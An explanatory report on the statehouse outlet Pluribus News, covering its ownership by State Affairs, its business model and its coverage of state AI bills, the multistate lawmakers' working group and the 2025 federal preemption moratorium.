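# Pluribus News and its coverage of state AI legislation

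## What is Pluribus News, who owns it and who reads it?

Pluribus News is an American digital news outlet that covers public policy in all 50 state legislatures. Reid Wilson, a political journalist, founded it in October 2022. It is now one of the newsrooms run by State Affairs, which sells statehouse news and policy-tracking software. Its intended readers are legislators and their aides, lobbyists, and corporate government-affairs staff. Artificial intelligence was barely part of its plan at launch but is now one of its regular subjects.

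State legislatures matter for AI because Congress has passed no general AI law and has so far left most of the lawmaking to them. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The states have been far more active. A research center at New York University counted 345 technology-policy laws across 48 states in 2025, according to CSMaP's *Scott Babwah Brennen*, though that total covers much besides AI. Bills also come in waves. By 27 January 2026, lawmakers in at least 17 states had filed bills on companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or partner, according to that day's issue of *Pluribus AM* (2026), Pluribus News' morning newsletter.

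Many state AI bills concern high-risk AI systems, which companies or agencies use in consequential decisions about people, such as whom to hire, house or lend to. Even a simple scoring program can be high-risk if it is used this way. Other bills concern frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, regardless of how people use them. California's 2025 law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and, later, other states have also written rules for frontier models.

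Congress could undo much of this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It targets state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). AI companies have tried to influence state and federal government at the same time. OpenAI's strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that aims to preempt the states (Stan, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, 2026). After the November midterms, Smith still expected the patchwork of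 state laws to persist but considered a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Founding and staff

Wilson had been a staff writer at The Washington Post and The Hill and had edited The Hotline, National Journal's political briefing. He raised seed money after consulting friends in advertising and public relations. He started with four reporters, two editors including himself, and freelancers around the country. The fullest early account is Peck's December 2022 profile in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, *Pluribus News Shines a Spotlight on All 50 Statehouses*.

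The disappearance of other reporters left a gap in the market. Wilson told Peck about a press briefing in Sacramento where placards reserved the seats for particular outlets. A colleague told him to sit anywhere, saying 70% of those outlets had closed or no longer sent anyone. There is firmer evidence of a decline in Olympia, Washington, where the number of full-time statehouse reporters has more than halved since 2000, according to the Center for Journalism, Media & Democracy's *Statehouse Journalism in Transition* (2025).

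Wilson also had a theory that what a large state such as California, New York or Texas does today, 25 other states will do next year and Congress the year after. The New York Times quoted a version of it in an October 2022 profile of the start-up, and Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) highlighted the same line. In a note on its second anniversary, Pluribus News wrote that reporters often notice model bills, the drafts that interest groups circulate to friendly legislators, but that legislators also borrow directly from one another across state lines. It added that small states can lead too, naming Iowa and Arkansas for conservative policy and Washington and Oregon for progressive policy.

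This is a sensible guide to where to look but a loose timetable, and Pluribus News has not kept to one number. In a job advertisement, it put the following year's spread at 20 states. Wilson's examples for Peck were welfare reform, the Affordable Care Act and criminal justice reform, which all reached Washington, so they cannot show how many ideas stalled on the way. Data privacy is a useful check because the outlet has tracked it. The 6 July issue of Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2026) reported that 23 states had passed privacy laws, and that the year's new ones largely followed an industry-backed template that Virginia had adopted in 2021. The idea did spread, but over five years and with industry support. On AI, Congress has followed the states only in part. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers AI-generated intimate images, on which many states had already legislated,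 but Congress has not yet passed a general AI law.

Austin Jenkins, who works from Olympia, does most of the outlet's AI reporting. He previously covered the Washington legislature for nearly two decades for the Northwest News Network, a consortium of NPR stations, and before that was a television reporter in the Northwest and the Rockies. His original beat at Pluribus was infrastructure and what the outlet calls "disruption". When Peck asked what that word covered, Wilson mentioned cryptocurrency, cannabis and banking, but not AI. In October 2024 the anniversary note listed "AI and big tech" first among emerging policy trends, and around the same time *Austin Jenkins*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), described his beat as tech policy. *6 tech policy trends to watch in '26* (Jenkins, 2026) still appeared under "Disruption".

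### Products and income

The free product is Pluribus AM, a morning newsletter that condenses state news into items of a few sentences. Each item ends with the name of the outlet that reported it, often a local newspaper or broadcaster. Pluribus News publishes its own longer stories on its website, many of them for subscribers only. The job advertisement also mentions a twice-weekly digital magazine, *Stated*, and lists hosting live events among reporters' duties. Pluribus News began holding events almost immediately, inviting readers in October 2022 to election previews with two sitting governors, the Democrat Roy Cooper of North Carolina and the Republican Doug Ducey of Arizona.

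Wilson planned to fund Pluribus News through advertising, paid subscriptions and events. According to PublishPress' *Pluribus News is a WordPress-Powered Journalism Start-up*, a post on a software vendor's blog, he meant to sell advertisements in the free newsletter, add a paywall the following January and draw on the growing sums that companies spend on state lobbying. As a result, readers who don't pay can follow AI policy through headlines and short summaries but may not have access to the interviews and bill comparisons.

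A Pluribus News subscription is priced about like a professional tool. State Affairs' *Subscribe to your statehouse*, a draft price page from May 2026, lists it at $167.71 a month, or $145.83 a month with annual billing. The draft still shows several alternative layouts, so the actual price may differ.

### The move to State Affairs

Evan Burns, who had co-founded a drinks company, launched State Affairs in 2020. It grew by adding established statehouse publications to its own newsrooms. It bought Howey Politics Indiana (IBJ, *Howey Politics sold to digital news startup State Affairs*), and in July 2023 it made a deal with Gongwer, a long-established statehouse news service, that Gongwer (2023) called an "affiliation".

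Pluribus News joined State Affairs later, and neither side has disclosed the terms in its public notices. State Affairs announced that the outlet "is now part of State Affairs" in an undated message that promised smarter tracking tools and gave a sales address, but no price or description of the deal. Other evidence places the change between October 2024, when Pluribus News still described its reporting as independent, and 18 September 2025, when an archived copy of State Affairs' *50 States* listed it as one of the company's brands.

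However, as late as February 2026, Pluribus News' *About Us* page listed its owner as CPR Media Inc., "solely owned by Reid Wilson". The page is probably out of date. It calls the outlet new and lists the launch roster of two editors and four reporters, whereas State Affairs' staff list includes a fifth reporter, Emma Kinery, who covers financial technology. But State Affairs has sometimes begun with a looser arrangement than a purchase, as it did with Gongwer, and being "part of" State Affairs does not establish who owns the shares. State Affairs runs and sells Pluribus News as one of its newsrooms, but whether it bought CPR Media, and for how much, is unknown.

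Wilson has stayed, with a broader job. In June 2026, State Affairs' leadership list, *Build the Future of State Government*, included him as "GM, Enterprise News" (general manager). Kyle Trygstad, the other editor from the launch, is managing editor on the Pluribus staff list, which also includes Jenkins as the reporter for disruption and infrastructure. Pluribus AM was still going out under the Pluribus name in July 2026. The two operations overlap, but a March 2026 Pluribus News newsletter credited an item on Michigan bills about teenagers' use of AI to State Affairs, just as it would credit any other outlet.

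Pluribus's parent company, State Affairs, advertises coverage of 50 states, but its *America's largest statehouse newsroom* lists dedicated newsrooms in only 14. For the other 36, the claim rests on Pluribus, which the draft price page describes as one national team. That team's five reporters cannot cover 36 capitols in person, and they follow topics across many states from wherever they live. The company's description of journalists embedded in statehouses therefore fits the Arizona Capitol Times or Gongwer much better than Pluribus.

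### What else State Affairs sells

In July 2026 State Affairs (2026) announced $70 million in "total" funding, which may include money from earlier years. *Funds for Real-Time Legislative Data Firm State Affairs* (2026), a trade report in Daily Research News, described the sum as new funds. The investors include the venture firms Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures, Tru Arrow Partners and Alumni Ventures, some of which have also invested in AI companies. The individual investors include Marcus Brauchli, a former executive editor of The Washington Post, and the two founders of the sports site The Athletic.

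The company presents its journalism as an input to its software. Its reporters produce more than 2,000 articles a month, by its own count, and its AI system combines them with bills, hearings and regulations to produce alerts and analysis for each customer. Named customers include Walmart, Mastercard and McDonald's. Customers need such a service because there are so many bills to track. State Affairs counted more than 135,500 in state legislatures in 2025, up from 87,500 the year before, partly because Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Bill tracking costs extra, from $188 a month per user on the draft price page. The platform also helps customers "coordinate outreach and advocacy efforts", so the company sells tools to people who are trying to pass or defeat the bills it reports on.

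State Affairs also sells access to readers. In *inform the influential*, a pitch to advocacy groups and companies, it offers to put a client's message in front of state lawmakers while they are making up their minds. The channels include newsletters, events and "branded content", which is advertising in the form of an article. Pluribus News is the first publication listed, and the named clients include Duke Energy and the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA. Wilson planned to sell advertising from the start, but State Affairs markets it much more openly as a way to influence legislation.

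*Arizona Agenda*, a newsletter that competes with State Affairs' paper in Phoenix, criticized this arrangement in *the bad news billionaires*, arguing that journalism whose real customers are corporations becomes market research or public relations. As a competitor that also sells its own legislative tracking service, Arizona Agenda has an interest in making this argument, but its description of the customers matches what State Affairs tells investors.

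### Who reads it

No readership figure for Pluribus News alone is public. The closest numbers are the estimates Wilson gave Peck in 2022 of the audience he hoped to reach: about 12,000 legislative staff, 50,000 registered state lobbyists and 40,000 corporate and government-affairs professionals, besides the legislators themselves. These estimates describe a potential market of a little over 100,000 people and don't show how many of them subscribed.

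State Affairs publishes audience figures for all its products together, and they are hard to reconcile. It said in its funding announcement that one-third of state and federal elected officials actively use its platform. That would be roughly 2,600 people, since the country has about 7,400 state legislators and 535 members of Congress. But it tells advertisers that its audience includes "7,000+" legislators, which would be nearly every one in the country. The first figure may count people who log in to the software and the second people who receive a newsletter, but the company defines neither. It also tells advertisers that it has more than 250,000 subscribers, over twice the market that Wilson described, without separating those who pay from those who don't.

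Some of the company's other figures deserve even less weight. On one version of its "about" page, State Affairs claims more than 100 reporters and 200,000 bills tracked per session. The same page names different managing editors for California, Ohio and several other states than the company's leadership list does. These names look like placeholders from an unfinished design.

There is less evidence of reuse by other professionals, but it is more reliable. Early in 2026 the Capitol Journal, a LexisNexis digest of state policy, credited Pluribus News for a count of state laws on pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run drug coverage for insurers. States had enacted 44 such laws the year before, the most in a decade. LexisNexis sells its own legislative tracking, which makes it a competitor of State Affairs, but it relied on Pluribus for this count.

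## How does it report on state AI bills?

Pluribus News covers AI bills mainly in trend stories and Pluribus AM items. Trend stories compare similar bills in several states to show whether an idea is spreading or stalling. Each Pluribus AM item covers one vote, signature or count in a few sentences. Three trend stories from 2025, published in January, March and November, can be read in full.

### A trend story from March 2025

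Pluribus News' *AI regulation advocates steer around more potholes* (2025) opens by reporting that a push for sweeping AI laws in several more states was meeting resistance, because the Trump administration put competition first and some state policymakers thought it too soon to regulate. It then gives the national background. Vice President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris the month before that "overregulation" could deter innovation, and venture capitalists and free-market advocates were campaigning against a patchwork of state laws. The multistate working group had just lost its convener.

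The story then covers three states. In Virginia, Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin was under pressure to veto a Democratic bill on high-risk AI systems. NetChoice, a technology industry group, had written to ask for the veto, while consumer and labor advocates complained that the bill was full of loopholes. The bill was a narrower version of Colorado's 2024 law, the first in the country to target algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decision systems treat people unfairly. Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed that law "with reservations" and asked legislators to improve it, and a task force had agreed on only some of the changes.

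In Connecticut, the dispute was among Democrats. State Senator James Maroney was trying for a second year to pass a comprehensive AI bill, after Governor Ned Lamont stopped the first attempt by threatening a veto. At a hearing, Lamont's economic development commissioner told Maroney, "I think we're too early here." Maroney answered that many people now wished they had acted sooner on social media. In Texas, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione sponsored a bill that opponents likened to Californian or European regulation.

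Pluribus News chose these cases well. Together they show that the resistance did not follow party lines, which a reporter covering a single capitol could easily miss. The story covers the other states much more briefly, with one sentence listing ten more that had bills on high-risk systems and algorithmic discrimination: California, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Mexico, New York, Oklahoma and Vermont. Readers can't tell which bills were close to passing and which were newly filed. Supporters of regulation then respond to the opposition. A Consumer Reports analyst, for instance, said at least four states were considering rules "considerably stronger" than Colorado's, but the story doesn't name the four.

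### How those bills ended

Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill later that month. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate, but the House never voted on it. In Texas, Capriglione replaced his original bill with a much smaller one that dropped most of the duties on companies using high-risk systems, and the state enacted it in June 2025. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the Texas act as an example of a law "more basic" than the European Union's AI Act.

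Colorado scaled back its AI law in stages. Legislators voted in 2025 to delay it, and in April 2026 the Trump administration joined a lawsuit to overturn it. Soon afterwards, two Democratic leaders of the state Senate introduced a substitute that would require developers to share information with the businesses that use their systems, and require those businesses to tell consumers when AI plays a part in a consequential decision. By late May Colorado had a replacement law, which *Morning Briefing* (2026), a digest on AI governance, described as much narrower than the original.

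Maroney succeeded on his third attempt, with a smaller bill. He told Pluribus News in November 2025 that he would focus on AI in employment decisions, because those protections were "the ones that we can get now". The 2026 bill passed the Senate 32 to 4, and Lamont's office moved to qualified support, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026). The House gave final approval in early May. Under the bill, employers must disclose when AI is a "substantial factor" in employment decisions, and companion chatbots must remind users that they are not talking to a human.

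The March story was therefore right about the general direction, since resistance stopped two of its three test bills that year and shrank the third. Its headline, which described advocates steering around potholes, was too hopeful for 2025, and the story gave little sign that sponsors would get laws passed mainly by scaling back their bills. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, later found that lawmakers had moved away from sweeping frameworks that year. Pluribus News reported the same shift in *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26* (2025), using Maroney's change of plan as its main example.

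### The newsletter item

Each item in Pluribus AM opens with a topic in capitals, puts a party initial after each politician's name and ends with its source in brackets. The newsletter was using this layout by 5 October 2023. On 7 July 2026 it reported that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker, marked "(D)", had signed a bill requiring developers of large AI systems to hire outside auditors. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the bill and that it applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The item cited the broadcaster ABC7 in brackets.

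In the Pluribus AM issues of 9 October 2025, 20 February 2026 and 16 July 2026, the first AI item summarizes Pluribus News' own story about several states, and a second, headed "MORE", relays another outlet's news from one state. In February, for example, the first item was about mental-health chatbot bills in nearly two dozen states, and the second, from AL.com, was about an Alabama bill to stop insurers from denying health claims based solely on an AI system's output. Someone who cites Pluribus AM may therefore be citing a local newsroom's reporting secondhand.

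Some items are detailed enough to be useful on their own. On 24 April 2026 Pluribus News reported that chatbot bills in more than 30 states fell into two groups. Some, backed by companies such as Google, offered minimal protection. Others, without industry support, would ban manipulative design and let individuals sue. Hawaii's two chambers had passed one bill of each kind and would have to settle the differences in a conference committee.

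### What it has covered since 2024

Pluribus's coverage has moved from general AI laws toward particular uses and harms. In August 2024, Pluribus AM led with California's "doomsday" bill, Senator Scott Wiener's attempt to regulate frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that September. In an October article, Jenkins presented them as the high point of a year in which states had moved far ahead of Congress. The Transparency Coalition (2024), an advocacy group that drafts AI bills and appears in the article, quotes it.

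In January 2025 he reported that 36 states had more than 300 AI bills between them and sorted the main approaches into five types, in Pluribus News' *5 ways states want to regulate AI in '25* (2025):

- **Comprehensive regulation** covers many uses of AI in one bill, as Capriglione's original 44-page bill did.
- **High-risk decision-making** bills follow Colorado in placing duties on both the developers and the users of high-risk systems.
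- **Liability** bills would make companies pay for harm after the fact, as makers of faulty brakes do. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores compared his proposal for frontier models to the way states regulate explosives.
- **AI safety** covers sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and companion chatbots as well as catastrophic attacks.
- **Transparency** bills would require companies to label AI-generated content, disclose training data or tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

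The sorting is helpful, although frontier models appear under both liability and safety. The "AI safety" category is also very broad, covering laws against both fake nude images and AI-assisted weapons.

Later in 2025, the newsletter shifted to narrower subjects. In August it reported that Illinois and Nevada had banned AI therapists. In October it covered bills in four states that would declare AI systems "nonsentient" so that nobody could claim they were conscious or had legal rights.

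In February 2026, Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) combined two lines of coverage, reporting that bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah addressed both catastrophic harm and harm to children. The bills built on the frontier-model laws that California and New York had enacted the year before.

Illinois, one of those four states, later enacted a frontier-model law, SB 315. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026) reported that legislators gave the bill final approval in May, and Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It is meant to prevent catastrophic harm, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that speaks for startups, counted Illinois as the third state with such a law, after California and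 New York, so the other three states in the February story had not enacted one by then. SB 315 may not be the Illinois bill in the February story, since the newsletter's July summary of it covers audits and catastrophic risk but not children.

Child safety measures advanced faster in separate chatbot bills. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* (2026) found bills in at least 29 states and called chatbots the year's top category of state AI legislation. Four states, including Nebraska, had finished their bills by 24 April, and six had by 14 May. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states with such laws by June, including the two that had acted in 2025. The 12 June newsletter reported that Colorado, Maine and Tennessee had banned therapy by chatbot, as three other states had the year before.

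Its coverage of AI widened again during the summer. Pluribus AM ran lead stories on AI in health care, the subject of more than 240 bills in 43 states, and on cyberattacks that AI makes easier. In July it covered election deepfake laws, which 31 states had, and legislators' worries about AI and jobs. By then it was also covering data centers, which it files under energy, including bills in 14 states to halt their construction.

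### Where the bill counts come from

Pluribus News takes some of its figures from other organizations. The count of 300 bills in January 2025 came from MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks legislation, and Jenkins credited the firm. The Transparency Coalition's *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025), which summarized the story the same day, attributed the count to Jenkins alone. MultiState's *State Lawmakers Propose Regulating Chatbots*, in turn, cites a Pluribus News interview with a New York legislator.

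The November 2025 story used the Future of Privacy Forum's finding that only 9.5% of that year's bills affecting private-sector AI had passed. The newsletter credits sources less carefully. On 16 July 2026 Pluribus News reported that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, citing only "a new analysis". The likely source is *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which had reported ten days earlier that more than half the states had together enacted over 100 AI laws. For many other counts, such as the 240 health-care bills, the newsletter credits only Pluribus News, so a reader cannot tell whether its reporters did the counting.

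Totals also depend on what counts as an AI bill and when the counting stops. Pluribus News put chatbot bills at "at least 80" in May 2026, while Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) gave nearly 100 for the year. A more serious problem is that counts give every bill the same weight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) argued that most of the 1,000 or more AI bills of 2025 were harmless, and that many only set up study committees. Although "harmless" is the think tank's judgment, its argument is a good reason to treat a large total as a measure of legislators' interest rather than of how much they have regulated.

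### How much the stories explain

The open stories cover the politics of a bill better than its text. The most detailed account, of the Texas bill in January 2025, mentions the duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination, the ban on "social scoring", the right to appeal a decision and a "sandbox" in which developers could test systems under lighter rules. The March story reports that Virginia's bill had loopholes but does not describe them.

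Newsletter items leave out more, and sometimes they omit what matters most in practice. The October 2025 item on Ohio's nonsentience bill mentions the ban on legal personhood. According to the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing liability. The liability provision affects who pays when a system causes harm. The July item on Illinois has an odd omission for an outlet that specializes in comparing states. It does not mention that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) highlighted.

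Pluribus News explains technical risks the least. In January 2025 it called frontier models "super powerful AI systems of the future", although companies were already selling them. It warned of "doomsday attacks" and biological or nuclear warfare without explaining how a model might contribute to either. The May 2026 story defines catastrophic harm much more precisely, but the definition comes from the bill and describes the size of a disaster, not how one could happen.

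The missing explanations may be behind the paywall. For nonsubscribers, the February 2026 story on frontier models and child safety stops after two paragraphs, before describing what the four bills require or who sponsored them. The May story on Illinois and the October 2025 story on AI personhood stop at the same point, as do two from late 2025 on advocates' model bills and online safety codes for children. The free text usually gives the size of the trend and names some states. Groups quoted in the stories sometimes repost them, so nonsubscribers who rely on reposts see the articles those groups wanted to share. Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger legislators, reposted *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, for example.

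## How has it covered lawmakers' joint AI groups and the preemption fight?

Pluribus News has followed state lawmakers' joint work on AI since May 2023, before their first group met. It first described the group as a response to inaction in Congress. By 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop states from acting on AI at all, and members of the group were organizing against that. At least eight of its stories on these subjects, from October 2023 to November 2025, are free to read in full. Its later coverage is mostly behind the paywall.

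### The multistate working group

Connecticut Senator James Maroney told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he planned to bring legislators from other states together to study AI. The resulting multistate working group first met on 14 September that year. Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* reported that the group had more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states. Maroney expected the group to meet every other week to hear from experts and review existing rules.

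On 4 October, Pluribus News held a panel with Maroney and three other legislators, all of whom later sat on the group's steering committee. Pluribus News reported in *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws* that one of them, Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had "zero faith" that Congress would act before his legislature met in 2025 or even 2027. By the time of the panel, more than 90 legislators from over half the states were meeting online. Pluribus News led the next morning's newsletter with the event, describing the panel of three Democrats and one Republican, Capriglione, as bipartisan.

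Capriglione's forecast was right about general AI legislation. He and Maroney had based it on their experience with data privacy, where they thought the states had started too late. Another panelist, Colorado Senator Robert Rodriguez, did not want to move as fast. He had already carried a privacy law through his legislature, and he warned that doing everything at once would be "a humongous lift".

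In 2024 Maroney arranged an online news conference to complain about lobbying. Five of the six lawmakers who spoke were, or soon would be, on the steering committee. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* reported that lobbyists had obtained the link and filled the virtual room, so a Georgia Republican who was due to speak could not get in. Maroney also gave the outlet an email in which a lobbyist for the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, proposed deleting every section of his AI bill except the one on election deepfakes. The association wanted Congress to write uniform national rules instead, which was already an argument for preemption, though the story did not use the word.

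Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reported that by October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. That is roughly 3% of the country's state legislators. The story drew on an announcement by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), or FPF, the Washington think tank that convened the group. Meetings alternated between briefings from outside experts and closed sessions where lawmakers and their staff could talk candidly. The steering committee, which Maroney chaired, chose the topics.

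Pluribus News called the committee bipartisan and listed its members' states. According to FPF's member list, the committee had seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency.

Maroney founded the group and was its most visible member. He is also vice chair of the AI task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures, according to Pluribus News' 2025 *Q&A* with him, and several legislators belonged to both groups. Colorado modeled its 2024 law on his failed first bill. He told the outlet that the technology industry had complained loudly about a patchwork of state privacy laws. Preemption is one response to that complaint. Maroney thought states could instead agree early on concepts and definitions, so that their AI laws could differ but still fit together.

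In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter on behalf of the group, and IAPP published it. They agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy law, that people should know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee important systems. They planned to release draft model bills by early January but stressed that no member was endorsing another's draft.

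### FPF withdraws

Two months later, on 25 February 2025, FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, announced that FPF would stop supporting the group it had convened. Opponents of state AI laws had been criticizing FPF on social media, and an op-ed had drawn attention to its government grants. Polonetsky answered the critics in the same statement.

Polonetsky wrote that over 90% of FPF's money came from the private sector. Its government grants paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technology, and none went to the working group. He denied that FPF was trying to import European-style regulation or had played any part in Capriglione's Texas bill, which opponents had attacked as European in spirit. Capriglione had worked on that bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that Brooke Rollins, Trump's agriculture secretary, used to lead.

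Pluribus News gave the withdrawal two sentences in its March 2025 story on resistance to AI bills. It did not name FPF, calling it only the group's "neutral facilitator". It quoted the phrases "inaccurate claims" and "misperceptions" without reporting what the claims were, so readers got FPF's side without the accusation or the evidence against it. The account was thin for an outlet that had covered the group from the start and had reported the previous October that corporations and foundations helped fund FPF. Pluribus may have published a fuller story for subscribers.

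The criticism continued after FPF left. In April, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was investigating whether FPF had used federal grants to promote AI laws in line with the Biden administration's agenda. Maroney replied that FPF had given only administrative support. He said in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025) that the lawmakers' group was "on pause" but would continue with a new convener.

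It is unclear who that convener is. In September 2025, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described it as a new multistate group that would give legislators a fresh start. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) explained that the forum is by invitation only and that participants may not attribute remarks to one another. It did not present the forum as the working group's successor, and a month later Pluribus News was still referring to the working group as a separate, existing body.

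### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed an AI moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Cruz had been planning something similar, modeled on the ban on internet taxes that President Clinton signed in 1998.

On the day a House committee took up the clause, Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester said that members of the working group were drafting an open letter against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Hester was asking Republicans who had signed the December letter, including Capriglione, to join. The group had lost its convener by then.

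Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing its AI rules would lose funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays to extend internet service. The amount was disputed. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* cited a Politico report that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, wanted the text to make clear that only $500 million in new AI infrastructure funding was at stake, not the program's whole $42.5 billion. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, maintained that the revised text still put about $42 billion at risk.

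That Pluribus News story, from late June 2025, was mainly about eight Republican state lawmakers who spoke against the moratorium at an online press conference. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, hosted the event. The story disclosed that the group had also coordinated a letter to Congress from 260 state legislators of both parties.

Several of the eight objected on federalism grounds. Utah Senator Heidi Balderree called the states the nation's "learning laboratories" and the moratorium a constitutional issue. Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, who had worked at Google for five years, objected to its length, calling a decade "a lifetime in technology". South Carolina Representative Brandon Guffey warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, citing a Florida teenager who killed himself after heavy use of an AI companion.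 Guffey said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI rules just to challenge it in court.

Amy Bos of NetChoice, the industry group that had asked for a veto in Virginia, made the case for the moratorium. She said a "temporary pause" would give Congress room to write clear, consistent national policies, but Congress had no national policy ready. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, told Privacy Daily in May that the case for preemption would be better if Congress had already passed bipartisan AI legislation. Pluribus News did not put that objection to Bos in its June story.

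The Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July. Shortly before, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported that the deal collapsed during the voting. Blackburn then proposed the amendment that removed the clause. It passed 99 to 1, according to the congressional record entry in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast "the single yes vote", but his was the only vote against removing the moratorium.

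Senators were less united against the clause than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to remove it even though he had championed it, and in May senators had divided largely along party lines over the idea.

### Super PACs and a task force of younger lawmakers

After losing in the Senate, AI companies and their investors prepared to spend heavily on elections. On 29 September 2025 Pluribus News described three new super PACs in a story that Future Caucus reposted. The largest, Leading the Future, started with $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and others. It planned to begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio. Meta launched the other two, one for California and one for state races nationwide, and was ready to put tens of millions of dollars into each.

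The story compared this with the California PAC of Encode AI, a youth-led group that favors AI safety rules. That PAC had about $120,000, mostly from individuals, while Leading the Future alone had over 800 times as much. In November, Pluribus News reported that Leading the Future had chosen its first target, Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the New York assemblymember behind that state's frontier-model law.

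The September story carried a joint statement from Fiefia, the former Google employee, and Vermont Representative Monique Priestley, a Democrat, who were leading a new AI task force for younger legislators at Future Caucus. Pluribus News interviewed them when the task force's full membership came out on 15 October, and the full *Q&A* is openly available.

Its first question was why another group was needed when the working group and the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force already existed. Fiefia said the new group was meant to complement the others. Priestley hoped it would connect them, and thought the conversation was different among people early in their careers. There was a more concrete difference in membership. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) lists six Democrats and six Republicans. Four of the Democrats, including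 Priestley and Bores, had signed the working group's December letter, but none of the Republicans had. The task force therefore brought in Republicans who had not publicly joined the earlier effort, and it was more evenly balanced between the parties than the working group's steering committee.

Pluribus News also asked how party affiliation shaped the co-chairs' views on the states' role. Both avoided the question by calling AI a nonpartisan issue. They gave fuller answers when the interviewer pointed out that Republican states such as Texas and Utah preferred a lighter touch, while many Democratic states wanted duties on both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their business. Fiefia confirmed that Utah had concentrated on deployers and said he told fellow Republicans that "guardrails are different from roadblocks". Priestley said she often focused on developers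 because she wanted smaller companies to be able to innovate, and she blamed lobbyists for making the parties look further apart than they were.

This policy difference matters because it determines who pays when a system does harm. The interview revealed the difference but did not cover how the task force would settle it. Fiefia would not promise specific recommendations ("Maybe, maybe not"), although Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* (2025) scheduled a bipartisan policy memo from the task force for early 2026.

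### The executive order

House Republican leaders revived the push for preemption in November 2025. New York Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who was on the working group's steering committee, told Pluribus News that the states had "a mandate now" to use the power they had protected. The White House and Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. This was the second time preemption had failed in Congress, after the Senate vote.

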